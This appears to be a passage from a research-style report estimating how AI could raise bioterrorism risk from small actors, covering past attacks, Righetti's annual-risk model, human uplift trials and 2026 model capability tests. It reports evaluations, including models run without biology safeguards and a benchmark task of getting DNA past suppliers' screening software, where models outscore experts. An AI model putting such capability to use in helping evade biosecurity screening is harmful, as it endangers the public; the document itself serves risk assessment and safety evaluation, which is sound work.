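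The toll could be this low because attackers lacked knowledge, because they were badly organised, or because hardly anybody wants to kill huge numbers of people. AI might supply the knowledge and some of the organisation. If the main limit was that so few people want to do it, better AI would change much less.

### The best-known cases

The Japanese doomsday sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to kill large numbers of people. Inflation-adjusted estimates collected by GovAI put the sect's wealth at between $0.5 billion and $2 billion and its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million. South Africa's state bioweapons programme cost about $30 million and Iraq's about $80 million. Aum tried several times to make biological weapons, failed, and turned to the nerve agent sarin. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and severely injured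 50, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which estimates that a competent release could have killed hundreds or even thousands. Aum wasn't skilled enough in practice and didn't plan well enough, and it was rushing because the police were about to raid its buildings.

The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, had a wealthy commune in Oregon with its own medical laboratory. In 1984 some of its leaders poisoned 751 people in a nearby town with salmonella, hoping to keep local voters at home so that the commune's candidates would win a county election. Nobody died. A nurse ran the project, which needed little specialist skill. The group was able to do what it set out to do, so its intentions were the main limit on the harm. Health officials at first blamed careless food handling, and investigators established that the poisoning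 was deliberate only about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused his aides.

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker needed no organisation and very little money, but had decades of rare experience and a professional laboratory. Some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin, which suggests the sender wanted to frighten people more than kill them. The letters also contained little anthrax. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, but GovAI calculated that such an attack would take about 20,000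 times as much anthrax as the letters contained.

Al-Qaeda wanted mass casualties and had an income of about $30 million a year, according to an estimate cited by GovAI. In 2001 a Malaysian member with an American science degree spent several months on an anthrax project in Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda lacked experienced specialists, and the American invasion cut the project short. The September 11 attacks were an easier option and cost about $900,000, but al-Qaeda's leaders had hesitated even over those because of their scale and complexity.

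These are famous cases rather than a fair sample. A broader database that GovAI uses lists 581 attempts by non-state actors to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Lone individuals who wanted biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 cases. These rates are probably too high, because failed attempts are less likely to become public. Someone who gets an agent is also still far from being able to kill thousands of people with it.

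### Ability, intent and success

The expected number of successful attacks in a year, λ, is the number of people able to carry one out, times the share of them who try that year, times the share of attempts that succeed. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success that year is 1 − e^(−λ), the same formula applied earlier to Bostrom's one-in-a-million guess.

Suppose 30,000 people are able to carry out an attack of mass destruction, one in a million of them tries each year, and 10% of attempts succeed. Then λ, the expected number of successful attacks a year, is 0.003, and the chance of at least one is about 0.3% a year. If 30 million people are able and nothing else changes, λ is 3 and the chance is 95%. A century could easily pass without a successful attack in the first case, but even two years without one would be very unlikely in the second.

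In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) calculate expected harm by multiplying the rate of attempts, the success rate and the severity of a successful attack. They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise both rates. They are less sure about severity, because an attacker still has to do the physical work.

The calculation treats all able people alike, although a state laboratory and a hobbyist have very different chances. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones are the greater biological danger. As in the ten-step weapons project in the previous section, an attack succeeds only if every step does. The actors' power follows a power law, so very many are weak and very few are strong. The chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for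 weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest.

The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the idea. It gives the expected number of actors who would complete every step if all of them tried.

| Number of steps | 1,000,000 hobbyists, 10% chance per step | 10,000 specialists, 50% per step | 100 governments, 90% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 81 |
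| 5 | 10 | 313 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 10 | 35 |

If an attack takes ten steps, the large number of hobbyists makes almost no difference to who is likely to succeed, but if it takes two, a successful attacker is most likely to be a hobbyist. Sandberg and Nelson similarly find that an attacker is likely to be a powerful actor, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. Among small actors, specialists and well-funded organisations have the advantage when an attack takes many steps. This is consistent with the anthrax letters, if the FBI was right about Ivins, and with the absence of any comparable attack by an amateur.

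*Who Should We Fear More* finds that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits actors most. If AI made nine steps out of ten trivial, a hobbyist's chance of success would be the chance of getting through the tenth. Montague (2023) describes the paper's model as concluding that graduate students and biohackers, as a class, make up most of the danger, though the paper's abstract supports this only for short chains of steps. Montague stresses that one exceptionally hard step could overturn that conclusion. A forecaster therefore needs to know which step is hardest for a given kind of actor and whether AI helps with it, because the average help across all steps can be very misleading.

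### Righetti's estimate of the annual risk

Luca Righetti's model for GovAI applies this kind of calculation to a single threat, in which one to five people, acting for no organisation or state, make a known virus and cause an epidemic that kills at least 10,000. Righetti estimated the inputs for three groups using past cases, comparisons with other crimes, interviews and forecasts.

| Group | People with enough money | Could make the virus | Of those, could also manage the rest | Would try, per million able people per year |
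|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs with laboratory training in biology | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 0.01 |

"The rest" means getting materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Multiplying across the rows gives about 98,000 able people (Righetti's simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each input, gives 89,000). The estimated chance that any of them makes an attempt in a given year is about 0.8%. Righetti gives such an attempt about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.15%. The PhDs are a fifth of the able people but account for three quarters of the estimated risk, because Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates.

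Righetti then supposes that, in a three-month laboratory trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%. He also supposes that it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Under these assumptions, the annual chance of an epidemic rises to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

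The ten-point rise among graduates explains only part of the increase. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups, and that graduates and everyone else would be twice as willing to try once they had a better chance of success. Adding these changes one at a time, using the central estimates, gives roughly the following.

| Change | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.15% |
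| Graduates' success in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' success also rises to 40%, and everyone else's to 1% | 0.68% |
| Graduates and everyone else also become twice as willing to try | 1.1% |

When the assumptions are changed in this order, nearly half of the increase comes from the one about willingness, which laboratory trials cannot test. The model shows the same pattern at higher values. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one per million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise.

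GovAI has published two sets of headline figures for this model. The full report gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, while GovAI's web page gives 0.1% to 0.6%. The higher figures are the current ones, since GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) repeats them and dates the work to 12 December 2025. The web page probably still carries an earlier summary. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were also 0.1% and 0.6%. The gap between the versions makes little practical difference because Righetti's own 90% ranges are far wider, at 0.02% to 1.4% without AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it.

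The population figures are fairly solid, and most of the uncertainty comes from the other estimates. Righetti estimates that 0.03 to 3 per million of the PhDs would try each year, a hundredfold range. The 20% chance of an epidemic also partly reflects an uncertainty that applies to all attackers, because Righetti gives only a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic. If none could, more attempts with those designs would not make an epidemic more likely.

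The model's number of able people can't be read as the number with strong ability, because the model uses average chances of success. A fifth of the biology PhDs might reliably make the virus while the others reliably fail. In that case, tens of thousands of people across all three groups would already have about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic if they tried, which is above the one-in-ten threshold. Righetti expects most such epidemics to kill more than 100,000 people, so strong ability at that scale would already exist. Alternatively, every PhD might have the same 20% chance of success in the laboratory. Each would then have about a 2.6% chance of starting an epidemic, and nobody would have strong ability. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since practical talent varies a great deal, but the model's averages don't show where.

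Persistence matters too, because strong ability assumes a year of serious effort. Righetti estimates that of the people who would put in one month, about 32% would carry on for three months, 16% for six and 8% for twelve. Most would-be attackers would give up long before a beginner could learn the necessary skills, so AI would have to greatly speed up progress in the first few months to make many of them dangerous.

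Aum Shinrikyo falls outside this model because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Righetti therefore describes the estimate as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI of this kind. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes a similar complaint from Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain model. They argue that the field concentrates on the lone terrorist with a virus and leaves terrorist groups and states dangerously under-examined. That is a serious omission for a question about all small actors, because a group with money and trained staff needs less help from AI.

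### How many people would want to?

Most terrorists want publicity, revenge or political concessions rather than as many deaths as possible, and guns and bombs serve those aims with far less trouble than weapons of mass destruction. A contagious disease would also kill an attacker's own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State both directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. GovAI cites research that found no sign that COVID-19 made biological weapons more attractive to either group.

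But experts whom Righetti interviewed named Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", as attackers who might have pursued viruses if they had had access to modern biology. A lone attacker may also have no supporters to protect. Some online communities have openly discussed using pathogens.

Estimating how often people would attempt this takes a lot of guesswork. Righetti's count of past attackers who might plausibly have chosen an epidemic weapon suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people per year. For comparison, Righetti also used known plots by Americans to assassinate a president. There have been about 32 in 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million people per year. The estimate of 0.03 for science graduates lies between these two rates.

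If that estimate is right, one attempt per million people a year is much too high for graduates. In the earlier example with 30 million able people, lowering the rate to 0.03 per million cuts the annual chance of a successful attack from 95% to about 9%. That would still be alarming, but whether an attack is close to certain in any given year depends on the attempt rate, which nobody can measure well.

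### How much the record can prove

Fifty years without an epidemic started by a small actor is strong evidence against a past annual risk of 5%, but it barely helps anyone choose between Righetti's figures with and without AI. If the risk had been 5% a year throughout, the chance of fifty years without such an epidemic would have been 8%. At 1% a year it would have been 61%, and at 0.15% it would have been 93%.

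The public record also misses many attempts. People abandon plots without telling anyone, and the police do not always publicise the ones they stop. GovAI counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually set out to use it. The Rajneeshee case shows that even a successful attack can be mistaken for an accident, at least when nobody dies.

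Attempts are much easier to keep secret than massacres. If there were thirty times as many attempts as the public record shows, and they caused the same few deaths, the success rate must have been far lower than it appears. The estimate of past risk would stay the same, but the forecast would get worse, because an AI that improves attackers' chances is more dangerous when many people are trying and failing than when almost nobody tries.

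People disagree about whether bioterrorism is rare mainly because few people have the means or because few have the motive. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes its rarity mostly to technological limits, and argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. However, many people already have relevant training, and almost none have used it to kill. Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine each year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history.

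The behaviour of trained biologists shows that intent to attack is rare among them, but not exactly how rare. If one in 10,000 of the roughly 20,000 PhDs Righetti counts as capable tried each year, there would be about two attempts a year, and the world would very likely have noticed. At Righetti's rate of 0.3 per million a year, there would be one attempt in about 170 years. Decades without an attempt are easily consistent with that rate, and fairly consistent with one ten times higher.

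The behaviour of biologists is also weak evidence about everyone else. Righetti assumes that experts are more likely to attempt an attack, because they know it is possible and are more likely to succeed. Ivins is a possible example. But experts may instead be less likely to try, since a PhD takes years of patience and cooperation, and people who finish one usually have a career to lose. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that AI will lend intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average. If skill and the wish to kill have rarely gone together, AI could be dangerous because it gives skill to people who never had the patience to acquire it.

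In Righetti's model, if all three groups had the PhDs' rate of 0.3 attempts per million able people a year, the annual chance of an epidemic would be about 0.6% without AI help and nearly 7% with it. The past fifty years are quite compatible with the 0.6% figure but provide very little evidence about the 7% figure, because nobody had that kind of help.

*Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* argues more generally that the past is a poor guide, because a wider range of people would attempt attacks as these come to require less knowledge, talent and money. Something similar has happened with drones, a less destructive technology. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 more in the first half of 2023. A forecast for 2022 based on the 2020 count would have been too low by a factor of almost fifty. The comparison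 has limits, since drones are cheap, cartels can practise with them, and they help cartels fight rivals and make money. An epidemic weapon has none of these advantages, so the wish to use one may stay rare even after the means become common.

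## Experiments on whether AI makes people more able to cause harm

Researchers can measure uplift, which is how much AI improves people's ability to cause harm. They give some volunteers an AI system and the internet, give others only the internet, and set everyone the same task. The task is a harmless substitute for a dangerous one. It either requires similar skills but produces nothing that could hurt anybody, or stops at a written plan. These experiments can't show how many people want to start an epidemic.

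The early trials mostly stopped at written plans, and AI helped little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two from 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 improved their answers slightly at most, and the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. A year later, few developers had published their own trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, and some groups used a version of its Claude model without safeguards. The models in all these trials are long out of date, and larger trials have followed.

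### Tests on a computer

AI made a big difference in the most thorough computer-based trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) The participants did eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions about virology to DNA design problems that required programming. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several leading models from the first half of 2025 side by side.

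Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio, since the two percentages differ by a factor of about 3.5. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, participants scored 41% with AI and 10% without it. Expert biologists, who could search the internet but not use AI, scored 31%. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time.

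The uplift was large, but participants still got more than four in five answers wrong. The questions were very hard, so this doesn't mean that AI gave bad answers to ordinary ones. The sample was also smaller than it looks, because ten people without scientific backgrounds answered six of the eight sets, alternating between using AI and not using it.

AI made no clear difference in one set of tasks, a long virology design problem. Participants scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper on the subject. If so, much of AI's value to beginners is in finding and explaining the right source, and it helps them less once they have that source. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

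The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. People who use AI badly could therefore improve a good deal without better models, by learning when to trust the ones they have. Safeguards didn't seem to hinder participants much, since about 90% of those with AI gave no sign of trouble with them in their written comments.

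This is fairly good evidence that beginners could already get expert-level answers to many separate questions in 2025. It doesn't show that the answers would have formed a sound plan, so it doesn't establish weak ability.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

The largest test of practical work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Four fifths were undergraduates and half were studying biological subjects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compares the 77 who had AI and the internet with the 76 who had the internet alone.

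The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks, because together they represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told the participants what to achieve but not how, and taught them only safety and the basics of using AI. The supply list they gave participants included many irrelevant items. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

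The design was strong by the standards of the field. The researchers assigned AI access at random and published their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of two funders, but neither had authority over the design.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
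| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Chance could easily have produced the difference on the core tasks. But the AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

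The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups when success rates were so low. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and outside experts had also overestimated success rates. Since only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance if AI raised it to about 17%.

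The trial still provides evidence against a large effect. A rough calculation from the numbers of people who finished puts the 95% range for AI's effect between about ten percentage points worse and seven points better. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly says the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. In the model described in the previous section, Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, assumed a ten-point rise in science graduates' laboratory success. The tasks were different, but a ten-point rise falls outside the range here, so AI models from mid-2025 probably didn't help beginners that much.

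The trial is weaker evidence about strong ability than about uplift. Its 39 sessions totaled 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, whereas the definition of strong ability allows a year. Nine of the 153 beginners completed the core tasks in that time, five of them without AI. With eleven more months, many others might have done so too. But the participants had a laboratory, all the materials and no need for secrecy. The tasks were separate exercises, some simplified, and completing them would still leave someone far from a weapon. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or finished a whole project by themselves.

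A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a result in the same direction. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to get bacteria to produce a test protein. Five used an OpenAI model from 2024, and five had only the internet. The AI group seemed to do slightly better, but with only five people in each group, one person's performance could have changed the result.

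### How much of the failure came from bad advice

In November 2026, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio re-examined the notebooks and AI conversations from the Active Site trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA assembly task. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. An AI model should be good at this, because it only requires comparing sequences on a screen.

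In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group asked for materials, 56 of them for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, so it looked as if the other 44 had known what to do but failed in the lab.

However, the notebooks showed that many people had asked for several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of those 29 did, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% if 56 could have succeeded.

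Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit, because nobody knows how the people who chose the wrong materials would have done with the right ones. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the hands-on work. If AI had steered all 60 people to the right choice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would have doubled the AI group's success on the one core task, out of three, where it had done worse than the internet group.

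They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope much better with badly worded questions than the older models did. Both improvements matter most for beginners, who often don't know what to ask and can't recognise a wrong answer. The original trial therefore probably understates how much AI could help similar people now.

It is unclear how much the trial understates the help newer models could give. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and another 17 in the AI group never got as far as asking for materials. Better advice about DNA would not have helped with growing cells or producing the virus, and anyone who failed at either would still have missed the main target. It is also much easier to test a new model on an old question than to find out what another beginner would do with its answer. The reanalysis is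 strong evidence that bad advice was one of the obstacles in 2025, but it only suggests that a repeat of the trial would show a large effect.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The trial and the reanalysis bear on an older debate about how much tacit knowledge protects the world from biological attack. Chan and colleagues conclude from the laboratory studies that practical skill remains a substantial barrier and that AI helps mainly with digital work. But a group of SecureBio scientists thinks people rely far too much on this barrier.

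In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. A person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher, or weeks without one. Following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but say the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

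Many people have those skills. Jia and colleagues point to the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American universities awarded in 2022, and to the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition to engineer living things. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence that someone working alone could do the same, because students have teachers, working equipment and classmates who notice mistakes.

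The Active Site trial offers better evidence on that point, and some of it supports SecureBio. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells within eight weeks, although this was expected to be difficult without a mentor because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Most people failed the DNA task, where much of the difficulty was in making the right choices on a screen. If tacit skill had been the main obstacle, one would expect more people to fail at growing cells than at the DNA task.

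Other results from the trial support the sceptics. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it increasingly thought it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners learn some techniques better by watching someone than by reading text, however good. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, which is hard to explain if a lack of advice was holding them back.

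Working scientists report something similar. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. The study wasn't a controlled trial, and professionals who already know the techniques have less to gain from instructions than beginners do.

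Both sides accept that people can learn routine skills but that deep judgement takes years to develop. They disagree about how much judgement an attacker would need, and whether AI can provide it. The reanalysis can support either side. An experienced biologist would probably have noticed that the AI had recommended the wrong DNA, so the beginners lacked judgement as well as good advice. But beginners would not need that judgement if the model recommended the right DNA. As models improve, people may need less expertise to check them, at least for decisions based on text and data.

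Physical skills may also matter less if machines do the work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA with the expected sequences. They also describe a robotic system that grew cells about as well as people do. A small actor using automation would need less skill, but would need money or deception to get such a machine or use somebody else's. Automation is therefore likely to help a funded organisation well before it helps a lone beginner.

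On balance, the need for tacit knowledge seems more likely to delay beginners by months than to stop them permanently, since many of them learned one supposedly difficult technique in eight weeks. That delay could still stop many attackers, if Righetti is right that most would soon give up.

### Planning trials with 2026 models

The laboratory trials used models from 2024 and 2025. Developers have tested people using newer models, but so far only on written plans.

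Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial conducted for the release of Beam, an open-weight model. Twenty people who had no scientific education and had not studied beyond undergraduate level were given five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. An expert then marked the plans against 14 points that a workable plan should cover.

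The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but these averages are misleading because nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

The trial compares two models and has no group without AI, so it can't measure uplift directly. But scores can't fall below zero, so the average uplift from Beam under these conditions was at most 0.4 points. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That fits the typical participant but may not fit the one who scored 56. A trial of ten people can't show whether this person was lucky, knew more than the others or had found a better way of using the model. If one beginner in ten can get a much better plan from a freely available model, weak ability is closer than it appears from an average or a median.

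Participants with more training did better. Anthropic ran two trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on planning laboratory work with a virus and one on planning a catastrophic biological attack. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, describes the 33 participants as biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in weapons. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with the model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37.

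*RSP Evaluations*, a companion set of notes, gives the average number of critical failures (mistakes that would stop the work from succeeding) in the virus plans. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3. In earlier trials, the average was 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with its successor, Opus 4.6. People seem to have made worse plans with Opus 4.6 even though it is the better model, so differences of about one failure may be noise.

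Nobody in the virus trial produced a complete plan. In the trial on a catastrophic attack, the graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. According to the notes, the model tended to favour complicated approaches over practical ones and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

If critical failures occurred at random and independently, with an average of 4.3 per plan, the chance that a plan had none would be e^(−4.3), or about 1.4%. With an average of 6.6, it would be about 0.14%, so the improvement between the two models would be roughly tenfold. If the average fell to 2.3, one plan in ten would have no critical failures. Real failures tend to cluster in weak plans, so plans without any are more common than they would be under this assumption. A person with a year to spend could also find and fix some mistakes. Even so, a model that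 removed two more failures from the average plan would matter far more than the change in the average suggests.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but did not think it crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

### The missing trials

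The trials since 2025 cover some kinds of small actor much better than others.

| Actor | Trials of knowledge or planning | Controlled laboratory trials |
|---|---|---|
| People without scientific training | Zhang and colleagues; Reflection AI | About a fifth of the participants in Hong and colleagues |
| Science students and graduates | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
| Biologists with PhD-level training | Anthropic | None published |
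| Teams of specialists with money | None published | None published |

No published controlled trial has tested a 2026 model with beginners in a laboratory, or any model with trained biologists doing laboratory work. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Chan and colleagues mention an experiment in which junior researchers successfully edited genes with help from an AI system, but the demonstration doesn't show how they would have done without it.

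One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for the research organisation METR, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers released four new leading models while it was running (METR, 2026). Finding people who could organise the trial was harder than funding it, which helps explain why such trials are rare. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the reanalysis came nearly nine months after that. Unless trials become much faster, forecasters who wait for laboratory evidence will always be looking at models at least one generation old.

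Trials with specialists are harder still. Researchers can easily recruit 150 beginners who are roughly alike, but the difference between two virologists may be larger than the difference AI makes to either of them. A trial would therefore need many specialists, or would have to test each one with and without AI. METR adds that success in original research is difficult to define, and that these trials need closer oversight because a realistic task for an expert is closer to a dangerous one. It recommends piloting such studies now and running large trials about twice a year.

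Laboratory trials differ from real attacks in ways that could bias their results in either direction. Participants may use AI less skilfully than a determined attacker would. In the Active Site trial, for example, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph, although one might have helped it identify what had gone wrong. Trials also miss any tools that other people may later build to make a model easier to use. On the other hand, paid volunteers in a well-stocked laboratory avoid most of the difficulties that an attacker would face. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

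### Would specialists become dangerous first?

The lack of trials with specialists matters because trained people are probably the first whom AI could make dangerous. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may gain more from AI than complete novices, since they can ask precise questions and evaluate the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields can use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with problems. Unlike a lone actor, an organised group can combine these gains with its own skills and equipment.

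Suppose AI reduces the chance of failure by a third at each step of the ten-step project from earlier sections. The figures below are invented.

| Actor | Chance per step, without and with AI | Chance of completing all ten steps, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10% → 40% | about 0% → 0.01% |
| Trained biologist | 70% → 80% | 3% → 11% |
| Leading specialist | 90% → 93% | 35% → 50% |

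The beginner's chance rises about a millionfold but is still negligible. The leading specialist was already highly capable. The trained biologist's chance rises only fourfold, but it is the only one that crosses the one-in-ten threshold. An uplift trial could therefore measure a much larger multiple among beginners than among biologists, even though the biologists' increase is the dangerous one.

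This pattern depends on AI helping everyone at every step. If AI mostly corrects mistakes that specialists would never make, as in the DNA task, beginners gain more and the gap narrows. The planning trials can't show which effect is larger, because they used different tasks, models and scoring systems. Their results are consistent with the idea that training helps people benefit from AI. Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote much better plans than biologists without it, while most of Reflection's beginners scored nothing.

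If specialists cross the threshold first, some small actors would have the destructive ability, but it would not be widespread. Suppose AI gave each of the 150,000 biology PhDs in Righetti's model a one-in-ten chance of success. At the rate of attempts Righetti assumes, they would make about one attempt every 22 years, and the chance of a successful attack in a given decade would be about 4%. That would be a serious danger, but an attack would still be unlikely.

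Even at a tenth of that rate, the model's 20 million science and engineering graduates would make an attempt every year or two if they all had a one-in-ten chance of success. The chance of a successful attack in a decade would then be about 45%. Widespread access therefore depends on how much AI helps people like the students in the Active Site trial. Any help from the models of mid-2025 was too small to show up in the trial's main result, and nobody has repeated the experiment with the models of 2026.

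## What current models can do and who can obtain them

Laboratory trials take a year or more, but evaluators need only days to test a model working by itself. SecureBio received an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. Such tests therefore provide the most recent evidence, but they show only what a model knows and can do on a computer. Small actors can also benefit from a model only if they can use it, and developers now reserve the least restricted versions of their best models for approved customers.

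### Biology tests against specialists

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of hard questions about laboratory methods and why experiments fail. A model must identify every true statement in a list to get a question right, so a partly correct answer gets no credit. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It did equally well on a revised version that is harder to answer by shortcuts.

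The public may not be able to get answers this good, because SecureBio tested a version with OpenAI's biology filters switched off and left out any questions the model refused. The comparison with people is also imperfect. Reflection AI points out that on a similar test about human pathogens, each expert answered only some of the questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and it did worse than its predecessor on two other biology tests. But when a model scores almost three times as high as specialists, gaps in its knowledge are unlikely to be its users' main obstacle.

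Using that knowledge over several steps is harder. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and a group of biologists on the same three practical tasks on a computer. The biologists had a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of programming, and they had up to five hours for each task. The scores below are out of 100, with partial credit.

| Task | Experts' average | Range for models that answered |
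|---|---|---|
| Design pieces of DNA that fit together | 33 | 70–100 |
| Get a DNA sequence past suppliers' screening software | 22 | 39–78 |
| Program a laboratory robot to assemble DNA | 20 | 51–100 |

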